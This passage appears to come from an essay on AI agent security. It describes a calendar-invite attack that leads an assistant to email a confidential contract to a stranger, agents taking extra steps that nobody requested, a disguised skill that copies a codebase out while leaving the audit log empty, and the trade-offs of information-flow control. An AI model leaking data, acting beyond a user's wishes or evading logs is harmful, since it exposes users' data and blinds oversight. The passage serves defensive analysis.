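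Suppose the worker asks the assistant to send the draft contract to everyone invited to Thursday's meeting, and the stranger has added their own address to the guest list under a plausible name. The worker has asked for an email, the mail plugin has permission to send it, and a system that isolates plugins would expect the calendar and mail plugins to exchange data. The invitation doesn't need to contain an instruction, because the assistant sends the stranger the contract by doing what the worker asked.

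Permissions normally specify which kinds of action are allowed, but Rashidi points out that this doesn't establish whether the user wants a particular action now. An agent can therefore take a permitted but unwanted action even without an attacker. In one experiment from the survey, researchers gave agents harmless tasks and counted how often they took extra steps that nobody had requested. The rate for Claude Code was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do and 17.1% when it didn't, and the agent's permissions allowed every step.

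Logs are of limited help in such cases. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Mitiga published a skill disguised as a testing tool. The skill copied a developer's whole codebase to an outside server over four exchanges with the user and left the audit log empty. Coding agents normally read project files and use the network, so even someone reading a complete log would have to notice that this transfer was wrong.

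Information-flow control comes closest to a technical solution. It tracks where each piece of data came from and prevents untrusted data from determining a sensitive action. For example, an address from a stranger's invitation couldn't become the recipient of a confidential email. *SPA* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo, in a system that also plans its steps before it reads outside content. Adding the flow rule reduced the number of successful attacks from four to none out of 949, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%.

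Most of the lost tasks were like the worker's. About half of the runs stopped, typically because a plan used the output of an untrusted tool as an argument for a more sensitive one. Sending a document to everyone on a guest list requires this step. A strict rule blocks the genuine guests along with the stranger, while a looser one requires some way to determine which addresses to trust.

The host could instead ask the worker about the one uncertain detail. It could send the contract to the guests the worker has written to before, hold back the copy for the new address, and show where that address came from. The worker may know that nobody by that name belongs in the meeting. This still relies on consent, but the question is specific and the held copy hasn't been sent yet. It would probably work only if the host rarely asked such questions. A salesperson who meets new customers every day would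 soon approve them out of habit too.
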